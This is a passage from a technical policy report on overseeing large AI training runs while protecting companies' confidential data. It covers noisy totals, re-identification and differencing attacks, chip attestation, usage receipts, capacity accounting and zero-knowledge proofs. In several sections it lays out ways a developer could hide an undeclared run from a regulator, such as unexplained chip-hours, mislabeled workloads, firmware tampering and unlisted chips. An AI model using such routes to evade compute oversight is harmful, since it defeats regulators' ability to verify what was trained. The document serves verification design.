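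Each additional publication weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. A customer that appears in four quarterly totals, each with ε = 1, has a guarantee of only ε = 4 for the year, which corresponds to a factor of 55. To keep the yearly ε at 1, the agency would have to use ε = 0.25 each quarter. The standard deviation would then rise to about 6 for the 5,000 customers, which is tolerable, and to 170 for the eight developers.

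### How many developers there are

The example of eight firms is close to reality. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only two had estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had passed 10^25. Where developers published too little, it often inferred training compute from a model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

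WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) reported that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26 operations as of October 2025, and expected more to do so within a year. Two forecasts from spring 2025 give an idea of the numbers since then.

| Forecast | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) | About 77 models by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028 | 81 models by the end of 2028 |
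| Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) | Not part of its headline forecast | About 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 |

Epoch AI's alternative scenarios for the start of 2027 range from 10 to 80 models. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to expect a number toward the lower end, at least if other developers have become similarly efficient.

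These are counts of models, but the privacy of a total depends on the number of firms. A company that trains five large models is still one contributor. The largest runs also remain rare in Epoch AI's median scenario, where only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Even if hundreds of models pass 10^26 FLOP by then, a few companies may account for most of the total.

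Estimates of real computing capacity lead to the same result as the invented figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips, in H100 equivalents, five leading developers used for research, training and serving models at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
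| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The best estimates add up to about 6.1 million. This total would pass the p-percent rule, because 2.8 million remain after subtracting the two largest estimates and the rule requires only about 174,000. Under differential privacy with a cap of 2 million and ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.8 million, or 46 percent of the total.

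### Matching a report to a company

Outsiders' ability to make such estimates is a problem for pseudonymous reports as well as for totals. Re-identification means working out whom an anonymous record describes by comparing it with other information, and large AI developers leave many public traces. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group finds data centers and measures their capacity, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarizes its findings on spending and chip sales.

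| Public source | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | When a site opens and, from its cooling equipment, how much power it can use | Seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit |
| Permits | Number and power of backup generators, and sometimes the owner | An air-quality permit for diesel generators |
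| Company statements | Power capacity or number of chips | OpenAI disclosed 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 a year later |
| Spending | An upper limit on rented computing | Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Chip sales | Growth in a supplier's output | Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the same quarter |
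| Model releases | The latest date by which a run must have ended | A new model appears in an app |

A rival could estimate Anthropic's chip count from its spending. At $2 per H100-hour, $10 billion would pay for about 2.3 million H100s running throughout the quarter. The real number would be lower if part of the money went to other infrastructure, but the rival would still know the rough scale.

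Suppose the regulator receives a report that an unnamed customer passed 10^26 operations in May at a data center in Texas. An official, or a hacker who stole the report, could try to identify the customer from a list of 12 developers. Permits and satellite images show which of them have large sites in Texas. Company statements show which sites had enough working chips by the spring, and a major model release in the summer may leave only one candidate. Four independent yes-or-no facts allow 16 combinations, which can be enough to distinguish 12 companies.

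Public sources still have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its data-center database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Even for sites it understands well, the group may not know who uses them, because rental agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. A leaked report from a compute provider could reveal this. For example, if satellite images showed a rival that a site has 50,000 chips, a report that one customer rents nearly all of them would confirm that the site serves a single large developer. Rivals can also buy analysis of such images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data-center model based partly on satellite imagery, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

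An exact total for the five leading developers would add little to what the public can already estimate. An outsider could estimate Google DeepMind's share by subtracting estimates for the other four companies from the total. If the errors in those four estimates are independent, the result would be uncertain by about 0.8 million H100s in either direction, roughly the same as the existing uncertainty about Google DeepMind. A cloud company that supplied two of the four would know those two figures and could reduce the uncertainty to about 0.5 million in either direction. Publishing a total therefore helps well-informed competitors more than journalists or the general public.

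### Subtracting one quarter from the next

Two totals that are each safe to publish alone can reveal confidential information when an agency publishes both. Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of one table for ages 15 to 19 and another for ages 15 to 18. Subtracting the second from the first reveals the figures for 19-year-olds.

The same can happen with compute totals from one quarter to the next. In the first quarter, the eight developers use 90 units. In the second, a ninth company opens a data center and uses 25 units, while the combined use of the other eight grows from 90 to 92. The regulator publishes totals of 90 and then 117. Both pass the p-percent rule comfortably.

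A rival has seen the new site on satellite images and knows that no other large one opened. It estimates from chip deliveries that the eight existing developers added between 0 and 4 units. The total rose by 27, so the newcomer must have used between 23 and 27. The rival now knows the newcomer's use to within 8 percent, which it could not have learned from either total alone.

Household surveys have some natural protection against differencing. They cover only a sample of the population, and statisticians multiply each answer by a weight that outsiders usually do not know. A compute total covers every large developer and has no weights, so subtracting one total from another gives an exact change.

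Differential privacy would defeat the attack by adding enough noise to destroy the information. With noise of standard deviation 42 in each quarter's figure, the noise in the difference between two quarters would have a standard deviation of 60, far more than the newcomer's 25 units.

Rounding to the nearest 50 is less drastic and would turn both totals into 100. But it gives no guarantee, because a rise from 124 to 126 would change the published figure from 100 to 150 and reveal that the true total had just crossed 125. Publishing once a year makes it harder to link a change to one event. The regulator should also avoid changing the threshold or the list of regions between publications, because a company counted under only one definition might be identifiable from the difference.

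### Protecting the run instead of the company's name

Hiding that a company trains very large models is rarely realistic, and some laws deliberately make it public. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Models above the law's 10^25 threshold normally belong on that list.

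The details of a particular run are much better hidden. Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity, but not how the company divides it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving its products. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments instead of final training runs. A 100-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Satellite images and company accounts cannot reveal a project of that size in a fleet that large, let alone its start date, its planned end or the speed the chips achieved. A provider's records can reveal these details, so a reporting rule should keep them out of reports unless the regulator needs them.

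For the largest developers, the regulator might as well receive a named report with very few fields, since officials could often guess the name. It would then have to protect the report as confidential company data. Pseudonyms and totals with added noise remain useful for the thousands of smaller customers.

The public could receive a yearly statement that, for example, between 5 and 15 companies had passed 10^26 operations. Publishing it a year late would also protect unannounced training runs, because most of the resulting models would be on the market by then.

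The regulator could publish more if the companies agreed. British law allows statisticians to release figures about a single business if it consents in writing, and a dozen developers are few enough to ask. But one company's consent can reveal information about another. If the developer with 20 units in the three-firm example published its own figure and the regulator published the total of 52, anyone could calculate that the largest developer had used at most 32, so the regulator would need the largest developer's consent as well.

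## Hardware attestation of what the chips did

A regulator that receives totals or pseudonymous reports has to trust the company that compiled them, and a developer with its own data center could invent the figures. Chips could supply better evidence through remote attestation. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and an outsider can check that statement. If chips also signed a record of how much work they did, a regulator could accept a signed total and leave the customer files with the provider.

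### From the chip's key to the outsider's check

Remote attestation works as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip's design should prevent anyone from reading the secret key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the system software as it loads. The resulting string, the measurement, changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software.
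3. An outsider sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with that number. An operator therefore cannot replay an old answer.
5. The outsider uses the certificate to confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip, then compares the measurement with a list of values for approved software.

The outsider learns which system software is running but sees none of the customer's data. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on whether the list is up to date and how much one trusts the manufacturer.

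A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a chip that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Its memory is encrypted, so even the provider's operating system cannot read the work inside. Intel, AMD and Arm have versions for ordinary processors. A customer can use attestation to check that an enclave is genuine before sending it anything.

An enclave also lets two parties who distrust each other run a test together. The provider could load its billing records, and the regulator could load a program that both sides have inspected. The enclave would release only the program's answer, for example that two customers passed 10^26 operations this quarter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of arrangement for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined,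 a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But using an enclave does not show that the billing records are true. To check that, the chips themselves have to produce signed records of the work they did.

### Usage receipts instead of customer files

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose that each chip issue a signed receipt for its part of a job. If three groups of chips contribute 4 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations to a model, a trusted processor adds up their receipts and issues a new one for 9 × 10^24. It then issues a final receipt certifying only that the total is less than 10^25. The regulator receives this final receipt, which leaves out the exact total, the number of chips and the dates.

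Each receipt would accompany the intermediate result it describes, so an auditor could trace a finished model back to the random numbers it started from. Because the receipts would follow the model instead of the customer's account, a developer that split a training run among several providers would still have a single count of operations, as long as all the chips issued receipts. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem that a developer could train part of a model elsewhere and bring in the result disguised as ordinary training data, so that the earlier operations would not be counted.

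A chip also has no record of who is renting it. If the rule requires a name once a model passes the threshold, the provider still has to match the receipt to a customer. It can use a pseudonym for this, as in any other report.

Today's chips can already count much of their own work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and an operator could interfere with them through the chip's firmware, its built-in system software. Ansari rates tamper-resistant metering as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, with another 4 years before enough chips have it.

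Until then, an auditor could check samples of a declared run. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model. The provider divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. During training, it sends the customer hashes of the values at the edges of every block, which commit the provider to those values without revealing them. The customer later picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and returns only whether the results match. The enclave holds one block at a time, so it doesn't need room for the whole model.

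If a provider had falsified 1 percent of the blocks, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. A regulator could use the same method to test a developer's declaration without seeing the model's weights.

### Adding receipts up to a data center's capacity

Checks on a declared run cannot rule out an undeclared one on the same chips. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the total declared work with the most work the chips could have done in the same period.

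Take a data center that has 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Its capacity is 10,000 × 2,160 hours, or 21.6 million chip-hours.

| Use | Evidence | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run of 10^25 operations | Receipts | 6.9 |
| Answering a chatbot's users | Receipts | 9.0 |
| Small experiments | Receipts | 2.5 |
| Idle time | Signed idle records | 1.5 |
| Unexplained remainder | None | 1.7 |
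| Total capacity | | 21.6 |

At 40 percent of peak speed, 1.7 million chip-hours allow about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Even at full speed, which no real training run reaches, they would allow only 6.1 × 10^24. If the receipts are accurate, the developer has shown that no undeclared run above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations took place there in those 90 days, and the regulator needs only that conclusion.

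At a site with 100,000 chips, the same unexplained 8 percent would be too much, because it leaves room for a run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations. To rule out a run of 10^25 operations at the same speed, the operator would have to explain all but about 3 percent of its capacity. Even at the smaller site, the same gap every quarter would let a developer fit in almost 10^25 undeclared operations over a year.

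A false label could hide more computation than the remainder does. The 9 million chip-hours declared as chatbot use would be enough for a training run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Therefore, an auditor has to recompute samples of that work too, or check it against other evidence such as internet traffic.

Without receipts from the chips, the auditor has to estimate how long each declared job took. Baker and colleagues give this formula for one way to do so:

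chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of the peak achieved)

The last term is hard to know from outside. If the auditor assumes 40 percent and the developer actually achieves 50, the training run took 5.6 million chip-hours instead of 6.9 million, which leaves about 1.4 million hours for secret work. If the auditor assumes 50 percent and an honest developer achieves 40, the same 1.4 million hours look suspicious.

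Baker and colleagues also suggest estimating operations from power draw, or checking whether the power pattern fits the declared work. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they can perform more operations than were declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a run declared as 10^25. The report nevertheless rates compute accounting as moderately feasible and less than a year away. Baker and colleagues think methods based on outside measurements are suitable mainly where a regulator can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

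### A second processor inside a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues want to build the receipt system into the hardware. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would place each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor." All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, encrypt results and sign receipts. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

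The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends keeping the processor and the enclosure separate, partly because different parties may need to make them.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that very strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years. An early version could use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers, with locks, seals and cameras for physical protection.

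The same device could also enforce rules, such as by blocking a training run above a set size or stopping the chip from working unless the owner installed an update every three months. Required updates are a privacy risk because whoever controls them could later make the device report more. David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEGs, wanted permanent limits on future updates to prevent this. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that such limits are probably not feasible in early versions. They suggest that a device that only verifies claims and has no mechanism for forced updates would best keep to the spirit of the original idea. The owner would then choose what to disclose, though a government could still require disclosure by law.

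### Six approaches and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues compare six ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They were considering treaties between rival states, where the chip designer, the cloud company and the developer might work together to deceive an inspector. The last column summarizes their assessments, which include no dates.

| Approach | How it works | Readiness |
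|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign their own activity | Some versions are common, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Could be added to existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters track power use, and trusted chips re-run samples of the work | Could be added to existing chips; technical problems remain unsolved |
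| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready to implement; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Already in use elsewhere; hard for others to verify |

Baker and colleagues expect that violators could circumvent the three technical approaches until research makes substantial progress. A domestic regulator that can trust the chip's manufacturer has an easier task and may not need network taps, which handle much more sensitive data than a usage total.

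Whistleblower programs also suit data minimization because they require no records about other customers. Many people could notice a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a developer could tell only a small, loyal group about a secret run, and automation may reduce the number of people such a run needs.

### What chip makers ship in 2026

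Nvidia now offers attestation for whole fleets of chips through its Fleet Intelligence service. A program on each machine collects signed measurements from the chips, daily or on demand. Nvidia compares them with reference values and returns a pass or fail. The service supports three generations of chips, but attestation works only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on Hopper, which includes the H100.

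On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States. The service is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites. When it first presented the software in 2025, Nvidia described it as optional and emphasized its use for maintenance. It also said that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

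The service estimates location partly from how quickly machines respond, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers. Petrie and colleagues note that such measurements typically identify only the country, and that a chip could delay its reply until the result only just confirmed that it was in the permitted region. An export regulator could then verify the region without learning the site.

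Besides identity and location, Fleet Intelligence collects readings on power, chip use and network traffic and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. Earlier experiments showed that power and temperature readings can reveal features of a model's design. A data-minimizing version for compliance would send only the attestation result and the country, and leave the maintenance readings optional.

The service covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of those in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone. Huawei, Google and Graphcore have also introduced or announced confidential computing for AI chips. Nvidia's pass-or-fail result covers a chip's identity and configuration, but not how many operations it performed or for which model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no vendor selling certificates that tie each output to the model and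 input that produced it.

### Where attestation can fail

Many chips in use have no trusted execution environment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's older V100 and A100 lack one, while the H100 and H200 have one that slows training substantially. Full support begins with the Blackwell generation. Companies replace such expensive equipment slowly, so a rule requiring attestation today would exclude much of the existing hardware.

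Ge and colleagues developed a partial solution that uses the enclaves already present in many servers' ordinary processors. These enclaves check random samples of the work that older AI chips do. In tests on language models, this added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to training time, whereas training entirely inside the processor's enclave took eight to nine times as long. The system checks whether a developer used differential privacy in training, so it would need further work to count operations.

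Attestation also moves trust from the operator to the manufacturer. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chips, provides the certificates and checks the results. Anyone who stole Nvidia's signing keys, or could force the company to hand them over, might be able to certify chips that do not exist or approve altered software. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence on hardware, though they require a lot of computation.

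The operator's physical control of the machines is a further weakness. In 2025, researchers with physical access broke the protection of commercial enclaves. A cloud customer may reasonably trust a large provider not to attack its own equipment, but a regulator cannot assume the same of a developer that wants to hide a training run. Ansari argues that the hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than to make it impossible. Someone then has to inspect the hardware in person for signs of tampering. Makers must also be able to replace the signature scheme after the chips are installed, because weaknesses in widely used cryptography came to light in late 2026.

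An unplugged chip cannot sign a receipt showing that it was idle, so 1,000 spare chips kept in a storeroom for 90 days add about 2.2 million unexplained chip-hours. An inspector could count and seal the chips, but until then the regulator should treat hours without receipts as unexplained capacity, because a developer could otherwise declare chips idle and use them secretly.

Chips that the regulator does not know about are a bigger problem, because they never enter the calculation. Smugglers apparently moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia, which would be about 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each. That many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a month. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, with possible exemptions for small owners.

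A matching measurement shows that a chip has loaded the approved software, but not that the software is safe or counts correctly. Linux, a common server operating system, has millions of lines of code, and in recent years researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it. Baker and colleagues suggest using much smaller system software, which experts could examine thoroughly and perhaps prove correct.

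Examining the customer's program would expose the code that attestation was supposed to keep private. If a rule sets only a compute threshold, a regulator can avoid this by attesting only the small program that counts operations. But the count doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or running a chatbot, so the more a rule depends on what the chips were doing, the more of the customer's work a person or trusted program has to examine.

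## Zero-knowledge proofs about a training run

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. In compute oversight, the statement could be "this run used fewer than 10^25 operations on the committed data." The regulator would not learn the exact total, the data or the weights. Unlike a chip's signature, the proof does not require trust in the chip's manufacturer.

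Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, give the general form of such a proof. The developer rewrites its computation as a long list of additions and multiplications, C, and shows that it knows secret values w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here x and y are the public input and output. For a training run, w contains the data, the weights and every intermediate result, while x contains only short codes that fix the data and starting weights in advance.

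### From the commitment to the final check

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built a complete system for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. With a compute limit added, the procedure would work as follows:

1. **Commit.** Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, the training procedure and the starting weights. A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it. To make one, the developer can hash every example, hash the results in pairs and continue until one value remains. It should mix in a secret random number, so that nobody can recognize a public dataset by hashing it.
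2. **Select the data.** For each training step, the developer proves that the examples come from the committed dataset. Keeping the choice of examples secret added 6.4 percent to the proving time.
3. **Prove the step.** The developer proves that the declared procedure turns the old weights into the new ones.
4. **Fold.** A program checks two proofs and produces one proof that both were valid. Repeating this combines thousands of proofs into one.
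5. **Verify.** The regulator checks the final proof against the commitments.

The compute limit is a small addition to the third step. In a June 2026 proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, have each proof carry a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

Each proof also shows that the new total is within the limit. The model's design determines the number of operations in a step, so this check takes one addition and one comparison.

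The developer does nearly all the work. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, folding 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and a laptop checked the final 4-megabyte proof in 0.18 seconds.

### Why proving takes longer than computing

Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that two large tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, multiply to give C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

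A(Br) = Cr

If each matrix has 16,384 rows and columns, the test needs about 800 million multiplications, while calculating C needs 4.4 trillion. A wrong C almost never passes. Many proof systems use related shortcuts for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in training.

These shortcuts require exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, because each sum rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Most provers therefore convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic and prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips would normally perform.

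The prover also has to process every intermediate result. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey with its own measurements, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fits on one chip only because the prover handles the model's layers one at a time.

### Three statements with different costs

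How much a developer has to prove depends on what the regulator already trusts.

| Statement | Cost of the proof | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The certified total is below the limit | Less than a second | That the chips counted correctly |
| The finished model has a certain property | Minutes, however long training took | How much computing went into the model |
| Every operation followed the declared procedure | Far more than the training itself | That there was no other run |

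The statement that takes the least computation to prove needs only a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. To show that a total T certified by chips is below 10^25, the developer proves that d = 10^25 − 1 − T is not negative. It splits d into 84 binary digits, enough for any number up to 10^25, and proves that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits add up to d when weighted by their place values. Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a huge prime, so a negative d would become a number too large to fit into 84 digits. The whole proof needs fewer than a hundred equations.

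A developer can also prove a property of the finished model without proving how it was trained. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of one 512-token test. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) similarly checks whether the result of training is close to the best fit to the committed data. Neither method shows whether a training run crossed a compute threshold, because a less efficient developer can use far more computing to reach the same score.

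### Measured costs

Proofs that cover every operation in a training run are recent. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which lets a developer extend the proof after each training step without fixing the number of steps in advance. Later systems covered language models but made the task easier by proving low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on.

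| System | Model | Proving time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters | 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, default setting | Add-on to a language model of unreported size | 17 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, larger add-on | Same | 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Add-on to a model with 7 billion parameters | 253 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Add-on to a model with 13 billion parameters | 327 seconds |

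The VeriLoRA figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* and were measured on one Nvidia A100 chip with an input of 2,048 tokens. Without the model's size, nobody can tell how much computation the 17-second proof covered, so it may not be the large improvement it appears to be. Proving 10,000 steps one after another at 17 seconds each would take about 47 hours.

According to the survey, the proof for the 7-billion-parameter model took 11,100 times as long as the ordinary step. This ratio seems too high. It implies that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds, but the step involves about 5.7 × 10^13 operations, which would take an A100 0.18 seconds even at peak speed. The comparison may have covered only part of the model. If the A100 ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the ratio would be about 550, closer to the factor of roughly 1,000 that VeriLoRA's developers reported.

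Better software may not reduce this overhead quickly. The survey found that no single part of the work dominates in all systems, so speeding up one part often leaves another as the bottleneck. In one test on a prover for inference, four successive changes reduced the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

Developers must also choose a type of commitment. Many current provers use elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break these, which would let a developer forge proofs. Commitments based on hash functions should resist such attacks. In the survey's comparison on one block of a model, hash-based commitments made the proof about seven times larger but reduced proving time by a third, although the two versions also used different number systems.

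### Proving every operation of a frontier run

The VeriLoRA measurement allows a rough estimate of the cost of a full proof for Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 31 million H100-hours to train. One A100 proved a step of about 5.7 × 10^13 operations in 253 seconds, or 2.3 × 10^11 operations per second. At that rate, proving the whole run would take about 47 billion chip-hours. That would take more than 50 years on 100,000 chips and cost about $93 billion at $2 per chip-hour, compared with $62 million for the training.

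The estimate assumes that:

- proving an operation takes as long in a 405-billion-parameter model as in a 7-billion-parameter one;
- full training costs no more per operation than training a small add-on;
- the work divides perfectly among the chips;
- folding the proofs costs nothing.

These assumptions probably make the figure too low, though newer chips would reduce it. The calculation here implies that proofs would multiply the cost of training by 1,500. Baker and colleagues, as cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimated a factor of about 500,000. Even the lower factor rules out a full proof for a frontier run.

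### Proving a random sample

A developer can reduce the computation needed for proofs by proving only parts of the run that the regulator picks at random. It first has to commit to the results of every step, so that it cannot change a false result after learning which parts the regulator has picked.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed such a scheme for a run like Llama 3.1 405B. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results. When the regulator picks a step, the developer reruns it and proves that 4,605 randomly chosen entries in most of the large matrices are correct, including the chips' rounding. If 1 percent of a matrix's entries were wrong, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. A single wrong entry would usually go undetected, but falsifying one entry would save the developer almost no computing.

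Proving one sampled step takes an estimated 2.6 × 10^13 equations. At an assumed rate of a million equations per second on each GPU, the proof would take about 7,200 GPU-hours. Proving a single layer of the model would take about 58. The regulator could therefore check 300 randomly chosen layers in 17,500 GPU-hours, at a cost of about $35,000, and have a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that had falsified 1 percent of all layers.

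Training itself would become 2 to 10 percent more expensive, mainly because the chips would have to produce exactly the same results whenever the developer reran a step, which ordinary training software does not guarantee. Hardware faults also make it harder to compare results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as such errors.

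The design still needs trusted hardware, because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of records for a computation that never took place. An auditor's device would hash the traffic between machines, and the developer would have to show that its records matched the hashes.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is proving the backward pass of training with the chips' own rounding, which nobody had yet done for a model of even a million parameters. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the model for each token. Both are increasingly important in leading models.

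### Rerunning parts of the training

The simplest alternative is for an inspector to repeat part of the computation. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023, having judged cryptographic proofs too inefficient for models with billions of parameters. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to show how the weights in each snapshot came about. Inspectors can rerun short segments and compare the results.
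3. Inspectors track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a large stock of unmonitored ones.

The snapshots give this scheme an advantage over a proof of one declared run, because a snapshot that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden one. Suppose a secret project used 5 percent of a company's chip time. Inspectors who examined 59 snapshots from random chips and times would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one from the project.

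Rerunning sampled steps also takes much less compute than proving them. Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly a million steps, and repeating 300 of them would need about 9,000 H100-hours. Proving 300 sampled steps with the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than 200 times as many.

But to rerun even one late step, an inspector would need the code, the examples used in that step, and the nearly finished model, which is the developer's most valuable secret. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes.

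*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes rerunning random samples in air-gapped facilities, which have no connection to outside networks. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature and become the better choice. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly suggests a data center that rival states verify together, and considers such a system possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. On a smaller scale, a secure enclave can do the recomputing, as in the system by Jin and colleagues. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that this system adds 11 to 36 percent to training time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the system also stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

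*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training usually do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the checker needs it to verify the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by cryptographically committing to the procedure as well.

| Method | What the checker learns | What the checker has to trust |
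|---|---|---|
| An inspector reruns samples | Code, sampled data and weights | That the records cover all the chips |
| A sealed facility reruns samples | Whether the results match | The facility and its hardware |
| Proof with a public procedure | The training method and the model's design | The cryptography |
| Sampled proof with a private procedure | Number of layers and approximate size | The cryptography and the device on the network |

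A sealed facility is the more practical choice today for a regulator that only enforces a compute threshold. It costs far less than a proof and, if it works as intended, reveals only a pass or fail. Proofs would be more useful between rival states that cannot agree on a facility.

### Proofs for models in use

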